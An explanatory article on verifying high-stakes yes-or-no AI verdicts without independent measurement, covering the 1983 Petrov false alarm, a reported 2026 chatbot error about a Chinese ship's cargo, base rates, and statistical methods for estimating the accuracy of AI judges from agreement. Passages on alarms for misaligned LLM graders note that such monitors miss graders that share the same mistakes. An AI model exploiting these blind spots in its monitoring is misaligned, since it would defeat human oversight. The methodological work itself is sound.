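# Checking AI verdicts in high-stakes yes-or-no decisions when no independent measurement exists

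## What does it mean to have no independent sensor?

AI systems now give yes-or-no answers to high-stakes questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer, whether a payment is fraudulent, whether an object on a radar screen is hostile, and whether another AI system's work is correct. A verdict is a yes-or-no answer on a single case, from a machine or a person. People usually test a verdict by measuring the same fact another way. A doctor who doubts a scan, for example, can order a biopsy. This kind of check isn't possible when no other measurement exists, or when none will arrive before someone has to act. Designers of missile warning systems faced this problem decades before today's AI systems, and their best-known failure is still the easiest way to understand it.

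### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The bunker's task was to validate warnings from Oko, a satellite network that had entered service that year to watch American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. The computers reported one launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five.

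There were no missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) concluded in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds above the Malmstrom missile base in Montana had probably reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensors when the satellite on duty, the sun and the base lined up. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out the sun's background light, but near the equinox that angle let sunlight in.

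Petrov judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also had a second source, the Soviet ground radars, but they could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon. That gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes of warning, compared with 30 from the satellites. The radars, which were the more reliable technology according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, showed nothing unusual. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, a 2013 interview, he recalled radar operators telling him they had registered no missiles, and added that no rule set how long he could think before reporting a strike. For the first 15 minutes or so, the lack of radar detections was very weak evidence of a false alarm, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. It became useful evidence only as more time passed. Petrov waited for corroboration, which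 never came, though accounts differ on what he told his superiors in the meantime.

Specialists dispute how close this came to war. At least three levels of command stood above the bunker, and on one reading of Soviet plans, nobody would have launched before warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov's remark about five missiles matters more to the problem of checking than this dispute does, because people in his position often have only such reasoning to rely on. The remark was a sensible assumption about how Americans would fight, not a measurement. If the United States had opened with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a true warning.

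### Why two kinds of sensor work better than one

The American safeguard is called dual phenomenology. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two different information sources, mainly infrared satellites and radar, must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, also uses the principle before any launch decision, to set the threat level when satellites detect a possible missile event, according to Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*.

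It works because the two sensors detect different physical signals. An infrared sensor detects radiation from below, whatever its origin, while a radar sends out radio waves and detects their echo from solid objects. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble rocket exhaust but returns no echo like a warhead's, and a flock of birds can produce a stray echo but gives off no rocket flame. An independent sensor is a second source of evidence on the same fact whose errors have different causes from the first's.

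The number of instruments is therefore a poor guide to whether they are independent. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began dedicating a satellite in a different orbit to the same missile fields, so that at least one of two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. Forden and colleagues present this as a direct remedy for the sunlight problem, and there is no reason to doubt that it helped. However, both satellites still detected heat, and a large fire on the ground or a flaw in shared software could have caused the same error in both.

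Sources can also lose their independence after the measurement. On 9 November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a Soviet attack because a staff member had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. According to Robert Gates's account, reproduced by the National Security Archive, the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The sensors were working, but the false data had entered the system after them, so having two kinds of sensor could help only if someone checked the sensors directly. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) describes, alongside Petrov's case, an earlier American alarm that radar and satellite reports did show to be false.

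AI may soon take the same place in the chain as that tape. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes Pentagon plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Human operators still interpret the data, and under time pressure they could well use the help. But if a program merges satellite and radar data into one verdict, a commander may mistake an error in the program for agreement between the two sensors. Agahi also mentions comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This is a good check on how the signal was interpreted, but it isn't a second sensor because it uses the same infrared signal.

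Engineers could trace one of the older machinery's false alarms to a tape and identify the sun's position as a likely cause of the other. By contrast, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

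Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* recounts CNN's version of events. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated as regular intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked closely at the report only at that point, discovered that AI had been used to produce it, and stopped the operation.

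The second use of AI changed the form of the claim but added no evidence about the cargo. The form matters because, as Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes, decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Petrov knew that the alarm came from a new machine, but the officers who received the ship report seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved.

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* recounts that officials went back to the underlying information shortly before the planned operation and found the identification wrong. Checking the reasoning this way can expose a bad inference from good evidence. It would not have caught a forged manifest or a misleading intercept, because a careful reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those too. An independent sensor would have been something like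 a radiation detector near the hull or a port inspector's own record of the loading.

This account calls for some caution because it rests entirely on unnamed sources. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used, and it is not known what checks anyone applied earlier. Three senators asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported failure, but the material they released does not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

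### Two errors and a base rate

A wrong verdict is either a false alarm, which is a yes when the condition is absent, or a miss, which is a no when the condition is present. A system's sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that get a yes, and its specificity is the share of cases without the condition that get a no. Lowering the system's threshold for a yes raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because there are fewer misses and more false alarms.

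A third number, prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. It doesn't depend on the system, and people who read an accuracy figure tend to forget it. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and the condition is present in 1 case out of 1,000. A million cases would give the following results.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
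|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict yes | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Verdict no | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, about 8.7%. The system errs on just 1% of the harmless cases, but there are 999 times as many harmless cases as real ones. In general:

Share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

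A no verdict is far more dependable here than a yes, since only about one no in 20,000 is wrong. Overall accuracy is a nearly useless guide, because this system is right in 99.0% of cases and a system that always answered no would be right in 99.9%.

If we add a second sensor with the same sensitivity and specificity, and act only when both give a yes, the effect depends on conditional independence. This means that once the truth of a case is fixed, an error by one checker doesn't change the probability that another will err. (A checker is any person, model or procedure that judges a verdict.) The condition concerns only errors, so two good sensors that meet it will still agree most of the time, because both are usually right.

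If conditional independence holds, the second sensor confirms 95% of the 950 real alarms, about 902, and only 1% of the 9,990 false ones, about 100. The share of alarms that are real rises from 8.7% to 90%, which is the rationale for dual phenomenology, but the number of misses also rises, from 50 to about 98.

A second sensor helps much less when its errors overlap with the first sensor's. Suppose that a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms come from a cause that also misleads the second. About 1,000 false alarms then survive from that cause alone, and fewer than half of the confirmed alarms are real. If the two sensors always err together, the share of real alarms stays at 8.7%, and the second sensor adds confidence without making the alarms more reliable. This overlap is called error correlation, the degree to which checkers err on the same cases beyond what their individual accuracy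 would produce by chance. AI models that resemble one another are obvious candidates for it.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 8.7% justifies action depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that the condition is present, C_f the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision in the same case. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, because it is a mistake only when the condition is absent. Holding back carries an expected cost of p × C_m. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

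p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so a single alarm in the example does not justify action but a confirmed one does. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1%, and one alarm justifies action even though more than nine alarms in ten are false. Calling a patient back for a second scan is roughly this kind of decision. If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 99%, and the 90% probability given by two agreeing sensors is too low. Agreement from a third sensor, equally good and conditionally independent of the others, would raise the probability to about 99.9%, which is above the threshold.

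The rule allows only two actions, but most organisations can also refer a case to a person or a slower check, though this delays the decision. In automated adjudication, the machine's verdict takes effect without a person deciding the case, so someone has to set the threshold beforehand. Even when a person is involved in the decision, they may not apply the threshold because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

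The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to obtain. Nobody has a credible prevalence for nuclear attack, and no warning system has ever faced a real massed launch that could be used to measure its sensitivity. CNN's account of the Chinese ship gives no figure for how often the chatbot misread a manifest. An officer in either situation could know the threshold rule and still have no defensible value of p to compare with the threshold.

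### When does the truth come out?

Getting such values requires verified cases, which are cases whose true answer someone has reliably established, often later or at high cost. The number an organisation can collect varies greatly with the kind of decision.

For some questions, nobody ever learns the truth. Suppose a court asks an AI system whether a man who has since died understood the will he signed. Witnesses and other AI systems may give opinions, but no later event will settle the matter.

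With missile warning, by contrast, we learn within about half an hour whether an alarm was real, because any warheads will have landed by then. That is too late to help the officer on duty, but engineers can use the answer to correct the system before the next alarm.

In breast screening, a biopsy will usually settle whether a mark on a mammogram is cancer. But it involves a needle, laboratory work and an anxious wait, and no health service would biopsy every woman with a clear scan just to count the missed cancers. The hospital therefore knows much more about its false alarms than about its misses.

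If a bank lets a suspicious payment through, it learns whether the payment was fraudulent by whether the customer complains. If it blocks the payment, it may never find out. A bank that blocks everything its system flags can therefore go for years without recording a false alarm, even if it has turned away many honest customers.

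## Can accuracy be estimated from agreement alone?

An organisation with no verified cases can still run several checkers on the same cases, at little cost, and record how often their verdicts match. People tend to read a high rate of agreement as a sign of accuracy, but how much it proves depends on what they assume about the checkers' errors. Without any assumptions, disagreement shows only that at least one checker is wrong, and agreement proves nothing because the checkers could all be wrong. If their errors are conditionally independent given the true answer, three checkers are enough to work out how accurate each one is without knowing any true answers.

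### What disagreement proves

If two checkers judge the same 100 cases and disagree on 30, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those 30 cases, because one answered yes and the other no. They have therefore made at least 30 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. In the other 70 cases, they may both be right or both be wrong, and we can't tell which from their agreement. If they were wrong in all 70, their average accuracy would be only 15%. Even if they were right in all 70, we wouldn't know how the 30 errors were divided between them. One checker could be perfect and the other 70% accurate, or both could be 85% accurate.

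Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, generalised this reasoning to detect inaccurate graders when large language models, the systems behind chatbots, grade other models' work. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every grader must reach on every possible answer. A program then checks, for each possible mix of correct answers in the unknown answer key, whether all the graders could have reached that minimum, given how often each grader gave each answer. If no mix allows it, at least one grader has fallen short.

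The counts of a grader's verdicts alone rule out most of the possible results. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the example of a test with 10 items and two possible answers. Before the grader's answers are seen, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items there are of each kind and how many of each kind the grader got right. Only 35 remain once we know that the grader gave one answer 4 times and the other 6 times, because between 0 and 4 of the first 4 answers can be right, and between 0 and 6 of the other 6.

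For example, suppose two checkers judge the same 100 cases, and we require a sensitivity and specificity of at least 80% from both. Checker A answers yes 10 times and checker B 60 times. If A catches at least 80% of the cases with the condition, there can be at most 12 such cases. If B wrongly answers yes in at most 20% of the cases without the condition, there must be at least 50 cases with it. Both can't be true, so at least one checker fails the requirement, which triggers the alarm.

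Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public benchmark in which graders choose the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie. The graders were the model GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators. GPT-4 chose the second answer 18 times and the panel 10 times. The 25 correct verdicts could be divided among "first", "second" and "tie" in 351 ways, and Corrada-Emmanuel found that any required minimum accuracy above 46% would set off the alarm. A user who required 40% would have received no warning, although GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties when judged against a majority of human experts.

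The alarm doesn't identify the faulty grader. It can also go off because the test has no correct answer key, which is a real possibility here, since the human experts agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. The same property makes the method useful for testing a supplied answer key, and *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) suggests using it where the key may be wrong or faked. The user can enter the key as one more grader and see whether the alarm goes off.

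The alarm's main weakness is that it does not go off when the graders agree on a mistake. The version based on counts also misses disagreement between two graders who give each answer equally often but on different items. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that counting their verdicts in pairs fixes this second problem, but no way of counting can fix the first, because two graders who make identical mistakes produce the same data as two perfect graders. The alarm is worth having as an extra check because it takes little effort, but its failure to go off is not a reason to trust the graders.

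### Three checkers and no answer key

Estimating accuracy, rather than just a ceiling on it, requires an assumption about how the checkers err. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records when nobody knows the patients' true condition. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solved a related problem with only two tests. Both methods assume that errors are conditionally independent given the patient's true condition.

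Three checkers can produce eight patterns of verdicts on a case, from three yeses to three noes. The frequencies of the eight patterns must add up to 1, so seven can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two checkers give only three free frequencies for five unknowns, which isn't enough. Hui and Walter addressed this by applying both tests to two populations with different prevalences. That gives six free frequencies and six unknowns, as long as each test is equally accurate in both populations.

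The estimate itself comes from how often pairs of checkers answer yes together. For checker i, let

J_i = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A checker's Youden index is the rate at which it answers yes when the condition is present, minus the rate at which it answers yes when the condition is absent. The index is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. The covariance of two checkers' verdicts is the share of cases in which both answer yes, minus the share we would expect if their verdicts were unrelated.

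Under conditional independence, the covariance is zero among the present conditions taken alone, and zero among the absent ones. The verdicts are related only because both checkers answer yes more often when the condition is present. Moving from an absent condition to a present one raises their yes rates by J_i and J_j, and the variance of the truth itself is p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. Therefore

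cov(i,j) = p(1 − p) J_i J_j

Three checkers give three covariances, and dividing them removes two of the unknown J values:

cov(1,2) × cov(1,3) / cov(2,3) = p(1 − p) J_1²

The same step works for checkers 2 and 3. We still need the prevalence, which comes from the three verdicts taken together. If we subtract each checker's average from its verdict, multiply the three results and average over all cases, we get p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) J_1 J_2 J_3. Dividing this by the square roots of the three quantities just found leaves (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which depends on p alone. Once we know p and J_i, the checker's overall share of yes verdicts, m_i, gives the rest:

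Sensitivity = m_i + (1 − p) J_i

Specificity = 1 − m_i + p J_i

However, swapping yes and no throughout turns good checkers into bad ones and gives a second solution that fits equally well. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that the checkers do better than chance.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives a real example. Three radiologists each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three found nothing in 1,513 men, and all three found thickening in 34. Putting the full set of counts into the formulas above gives a prevalence of 5.4%, and a sensitivity of 76.5% and a specificity of 98.9% for the first radiologist. These match the figures Walter and Irwig obtained by computer fitting. The sensitivities are uncertain,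 with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because the estimate implies only about 90 of the men had the condition.

### Fitting the model step by step

The formulas become awkward with more checkers or with missing verdicts. Dawid and Skene instead used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which improves a first guess in repeated rounds:

1. Guess the truth of each case, for example by taking the majority verdict.
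2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate the prevalence and each checker's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that the condition is present in each case. A yes from an accurate checker now counts for more than a yes from a poor one.
4. Go back to step 2, counting a case with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a present condition and 0.3 of an absent one. Stop when the figures settle.

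Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as slow but sure. For the radiologists, Walter and Irwig started from the majority opinion and reached a satisfactory answer after three rounds. A fourth radiologist would have given them 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns. The extra six make it possible to test whether conditional independence fits the data, but they warn that this test may easily miss a violation.

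The procedure estimates error rates without comparing any verdict with the truth. It finds the rates that would best explain the agreement if the truth were the only reason for it.

### How shared errors inflate the estimate

Suppose three checkers judge the same 1,000 cases, half of which have the condition, and each checker is right 80% of the time. In one scenario, their errors are conditionally independent. In the other, all three are wrong on the same 100 difficult cases, and each is wrong alone on a different 100.

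| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 260 | 350 |
| Two yes, one no | 240 | 150 |
| One yes, two no | 240 | 150 |
| Three no | 260 | 350 |
| True accuracy of each checker | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy estimated by the method | 80% | 88.7% |

When the checkers share errors, the covariance between each pair is 0.15 instead of 0.09. The method treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy and estimates 88.7%. Three independent checkers, each 88.7% accurate, would produce exactly the same counts of 350, 150, 150 and 350, so an analyst who had only these counts could not tell that the estimate was wrong.

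The result can be worse if only some checkers share errors. Suppose checkers A and B are copies of the same system, C errs independently, and all three are still 80% accurate. The method then estimates that A and B are 100% accurate and C only 68%. An organisation that followed these estimates would drop C, its only independent check.

The radiologists may be a real case of this. Reader 2 appeared to be the least accurate, with an estimated sensitivity of 64%, but Walter and Irwig point out that the data are equally consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3. They expect such correlations to be positive in general, because doctors with similar training are likely to misread the same patients, and some patients are harder to diagnose.

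Shared errors sometimes produce an impossible answer. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) derives an exact solution for three independent classifiers and treats impossible answers as an alarm. But the alarm is unreliable. In one test on a standard dataset, the method gave accuracy estimates that seemed correct but estimated the prevalence at 21.1%, when it was actually 40%.

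Assuming independence is sometimes reasonable, though. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* applied a model of this type to different ways of detecting a gene variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Laboratory methods that work differently have fewer reasons to fail on the same sample. This argument is harder to make for language models, which often learn from overlapping text.

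### Can a better model allow for dependence?

The obvious remedy is to add the shared errors to the model. Statisticians call models of this kind latent class models, because the true class of each case is hidden, and they have several ways to include shared errors. One is to let difficulty vary smoothly across cases, and another is to assume that some cases are so clear that every test gets them right.

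Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that the choice of dependence model matters and that the data may not show which model is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises this line of work and reports that different dependence models gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with ten or fewer tests it was typically very difficult to tell statistically which model was right. Few clinics run more than ten tests for one disease, and few organisations would run that many different AI systems on one decision.

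*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models on simulated patients whose true condition was known. The simulations used five tests, a prevalence of 20%, and groups of 300 or 3,000 patients. The tests' errors were conditionally independent in one scenario and correlated in various ways in the other four. The multivariate probit model gives each pair of tests its own correlation. The simpler latent trait model gives each test one number, and these numbers determine all the correlations.

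The probit model did best overall. The latent trait model did acceptably when the simulated data had the structure it assumes, but failed when some pairs of tests were much more strongly correlated than others. In those cases it was sometimes worse than the model that assumes independence, which itself did badly in most of the correlated scenarios. When the tests' errors were independent, the probit model was about as accurate as the independence model. With 300 patients, its typical errors in estimating sensitivity and specificity added up to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the independence model.

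This is good evidence for preferring the flexible model, but the simulated analyses did not rely on test results alone. Five tests give 31 free frequencies, and the probit model has 31 unknowns: the prevalence, ten accuracy figures and 20 correlations. Cerullo and colleagues therefore supplied prior information, including a fairly good estimate of one test's accuracy. In the scenarios modelled on infectious disease, for instance, they centred their prior for that test's specificity on its true value, 99%. Someone checking a new AI system may have no test whose accuracy is already known this well.

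Analysts can also use their knowledge of the checkers to decide where to expect dependence. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* evaluated four algorithms for finding pneumonia cases in hospital data. The researchers began with a model that assumed independence, then added dependence between the algorithm based on diagnostic codes and two others, one based on the recorded reason for treatment and one on radiology. Comparing the models is sensible because it shows whether the conclusions depend on the independence assumption, but it covers only the kinds of dependence that the analysts thought to include.

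### What remains if errors can depend on each other in any way

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if we assume nothing about how errors are related, agreement data cannot rule out any prevalence from 0 to 1.

The proof takes one line. Let f(u) be the observed frequency of a pattern of verdicts u, such as yes-yes-no. Let f₁(u) be its frequency among present conditions and f₀(u) its frequency among absent ones. Whatever the prevalence p is,

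f(u) = p f₁(u) + (1 − p) f₀(u)

Now suppose f₁ and f₀ both equal f. The right-hand side becomes p f(u) + (1 − p) f(u), which is f(u) for every p. The data therefore fit any prevalence equally well.

In this solution, the checkers' verdicts are unrelated to the condition and agree for some other reason. Suppose several fraud detectors all flag payments made at night. They would agree almost perfectly, but if fraud were no more common at night than during the day, their agreement would carry no information about fraud. Adding more payments or more detectors of the same kind would not help. Chen and colleagues also prove that any method whose 95% confidence intervals are valid under every form of dependence must return the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

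Assuming that the checkers are better than this may not help unless we set a reasonably high minimum for both sensitivity and specificity. We could assume that they answer yes at least as often when the condition is present as when it is absent, but Chen and colleagues show that this changes nothing, because the two rates could still be equal. Even a small guaranteed difference may not help. If a checker answers yes in 10% of cases, we could require its yes rate to be 10 percentage points higher when the condition is present than when it is absent, and its overall yes rate would still fit any prevalence.

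Suppose we know that a checker's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and that it answers yes in a share m of cases. The yes verdicts must include at least a share a of the present conditions, so m ≥ pa. They can include at most all of the present conditions and a share 1 − b of the absent ones, so m ≤ p + (1 − p)(1 − b). Rearranging these gives

(m + b − 1) / b ≤ p ≤ m / a

with the lower bound set to 0 if it is negative and the upper bound to 1 if it exceeds 1. For a checker that answers yes in 10% of cases, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.95, the prevalence must lie between 5.3% and 11.1%. With only the yes rate and these two minimums, no method could give a narrower range.

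At the lower end of the range, about 53% of this checker's yes verdicts are correct, and at the upper end all of them are. Acting on a yes is therefore justified throughout the range if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, we can't determine from the bounds alone whether to act.

The minimum specificity matters most when yes verdicts are rare. If b were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the lower bound would fall to zero, because false alarms alone could then account for all the yes verdicts.

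Each additional checker with known minimums gives its own range, and the prevalence must lie in all of them, whether or not the checkers are independent. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one minimum is wrong. This is the same contradiction that set off the alarm for checkers A and B earlier.

It matters which checker gave which verdict, because two yeses from reliable models are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones, and a simple vote count treats them the same. In a trial with three language models that labelled text as toxic or not, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the range by using each model's accuracy instead of the vote count. The minimums have to come from outside the agreement data, usually from verified cases.

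### Asking the same model again

An organisation with only one AI system can ask it the same question several times. The answers may differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Because all the answers come from the same system, they can share the same errors, so ten answers can't substitute for ten separate checkers.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how useful the repeats are. They asked seven freely downloadable models to judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, and Zhang and Martinez compared the resulting 52,500 judgments with human labels.

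The value of the repeats depends on the correlation ρ between two judgments of the same item by the same model, once we know whether the item is correct. It is 0 if the repeats are conditionally independent and 1 if they are always identical. For N repeats,

Effective number of independent judgments = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In the part of the data where about half of the answers were correct, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten repeats were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, had a correlation of about 0.72. Ten repeats were then worth 1.34 independent judgments, and by the formula an unlimited number would be worth only 1.39. The models were small by late-2026 standards, but the correlation had no apparent relation to size within the range tested.

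Zhang and Martinez then fitted a standard latent class model, which treats the repeats as conditionally independent, in 42 settings, each a combination of AI model, prompt and dataset. It underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value. The reason is the same as in the table of shared errors. An AI model that repeats its mistakes looks accurate if we take consistency as evidence of accuracy.

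Their alternative is a beta-binomial latent class model, which assumes that each item has its own probability of getting a yes, fixed across repeats. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with one average for correct items and another for incorrect ones. A single parameter, ρ, describes how much the items vary around both averages. Some incorrect items can therefore receive ten yeses out of ten, and the model estimates how many such items there are partly from the number of items with mixed answers.

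This assumption about the shape of the distribution makes an estimate possible without labels, despite the result by Chen and colleagues. Three repeats per item are enough if ρ is known or zero, but the model generally needs five if ρ is unknown.

In the balanced dataset, the 95% intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings, compared with none for the standard model. But they were about twelve times as wide as the standard model's, at 53 percentage points on average. Intervals that wide reflect the uncertainty, but they will seldom be enough to approve a system for a high-stakes decision.

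The model also depends on the AI system accepting correct items more often than incorrect ones. This condition failed in seven settings on a harder dataset, where the researchers had withheld the reference answer, and the fitted model ranked items worse than chance. The repeats alone can't reveal this problem, because a system that is usually wrong can produce the same counts as one that is usually right.

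Very strong correlation between repeats can make the estimated error rate much too low even when this condition holds. Zhang and Martinez ran simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and ten repeats per item. The beta-binomial model underestimated the rate by only 1.6 percentage points when the correlation ρ was 0.5, but by 18.7 points when it was 0.9. With the standard prompt on the balanced dataset, six of the seven real models had correlations above 0.7. If a system gives the same verdict on every repeat of an item, ρ is 1, and no number of repeats can recover its error rates.

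## How much can a few verified cases show?

With a few hundred verified cases, an organisation can measure a checker's error rates directly instead of inferring them from agreement. It can then use those rates to correct the checker's count on thousands of unverified cases. The arithmetic is simple, but the correction is valid only if the checker errs at the same rates on the unverified cases, which is often false.

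### Correcting an unverified count

Suppose an AI checker flags 1,800 of 10,000 customer-service answers as wrong, or 18%. Experts separately verify 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and the checker flags 90 of the wrong answers and passes 90 of the right ones. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore both about 90%. Its flags are a mixture of wrong answers that it caught and right answers that it flagged by mistake, so

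Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case, the corrected error rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 10%. About 1,000 answers are wrong rather than 1,800, and half of the flags are false alarms. We can use the correction to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not to identify them.

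The correction divides by the checker's Youden index, so it becomes unstable as the index approaches zero. The table compares this checker with a weak one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 55%. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the weak checker flags 46% of all answers. The table shows what the formula gives if the experts' sample puts the specificity 3 percentage points too low or too high, an ordinary error with 100 verified right answers.

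| Estimate of specificity | Corrected rate, strong checker | Corrected rate, weak checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 6.5% | −28.6% |
| Exactly right | 10% | 10% |
| 3 points too high | 13.3% | 30.8% |

A negative rate is impossible, and 30.8% is three times the true rate. When the index is zero, the formula divides by zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) proposes using the index to flag corrected estimates that may be unreliable.

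The sample also needs enough of both right and wrong answers. If only 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about two wrong ones, which is too few to estimate sensitivity.

### Certifying a system with an imperfect AI judge

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for certifying that a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People and a second model, the AI judge, both grade a small sample of the model's answers, and comparing their grades gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge then grades a much larger set alone. The test converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags as failures, and lowers that second limit to allow for chance errors in all the estimates.

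One of Feng and colleagues' simulated settings had a failure limit of 25%, an allowed 5% risk of certifying a model that should not pass, 100 human labels and 10,000 AI verdicts. If the AI judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it would flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. If 20 of the 100 labelled answers are failures, a model passes under their formula only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 18.7%. If the developers knew the judge's error rates exactly, a corrected rate of 24.1% would be enough.

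Under the same kind of approximation, a test using only the 100 human labels would require a failure rate below about 17.9%. Adding the 10,000 AI verdicts makes the test only slightly less strict. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 labels, so more human labels would help far more than more AI verdicts.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, Feng and colleagues kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. Their test rejected fewer good models than a test using only human labels when the AI judge was accurate, but not when it was poor. Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that uses human labels to correct the AI judge's average without modelling its error rates, usually did even better. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their approach shows how good an AI judge has to be before it is worth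 using.

The paper describes the 5% limit as guaranteed, but its theorem allows the risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks only as the square root of the sample sizes grows, including the number of verified failures. When failures are rare, the sample contains few of them, so the guarantee is weakest for the failures a high-stakes user is likely to worry about.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for getting more out of a small number of labels. It estimates the failure rate and the AI judge's error rates together, choosing the values that best explain both the human labels and the AI verdicts. It restricts each error rate to a range calculated from the human labels, to keep the estimates plausible. Compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference, this reduced the mean squared error (the average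 squared distance between the estimate and the truth) by up to about 9%. A version that estimates error rates separately for cases where the AI judge is more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having up to about 10% and 40% more human labels. This helps when expert labels are expensive, but it doesn't change what a sample of 100 can prove.

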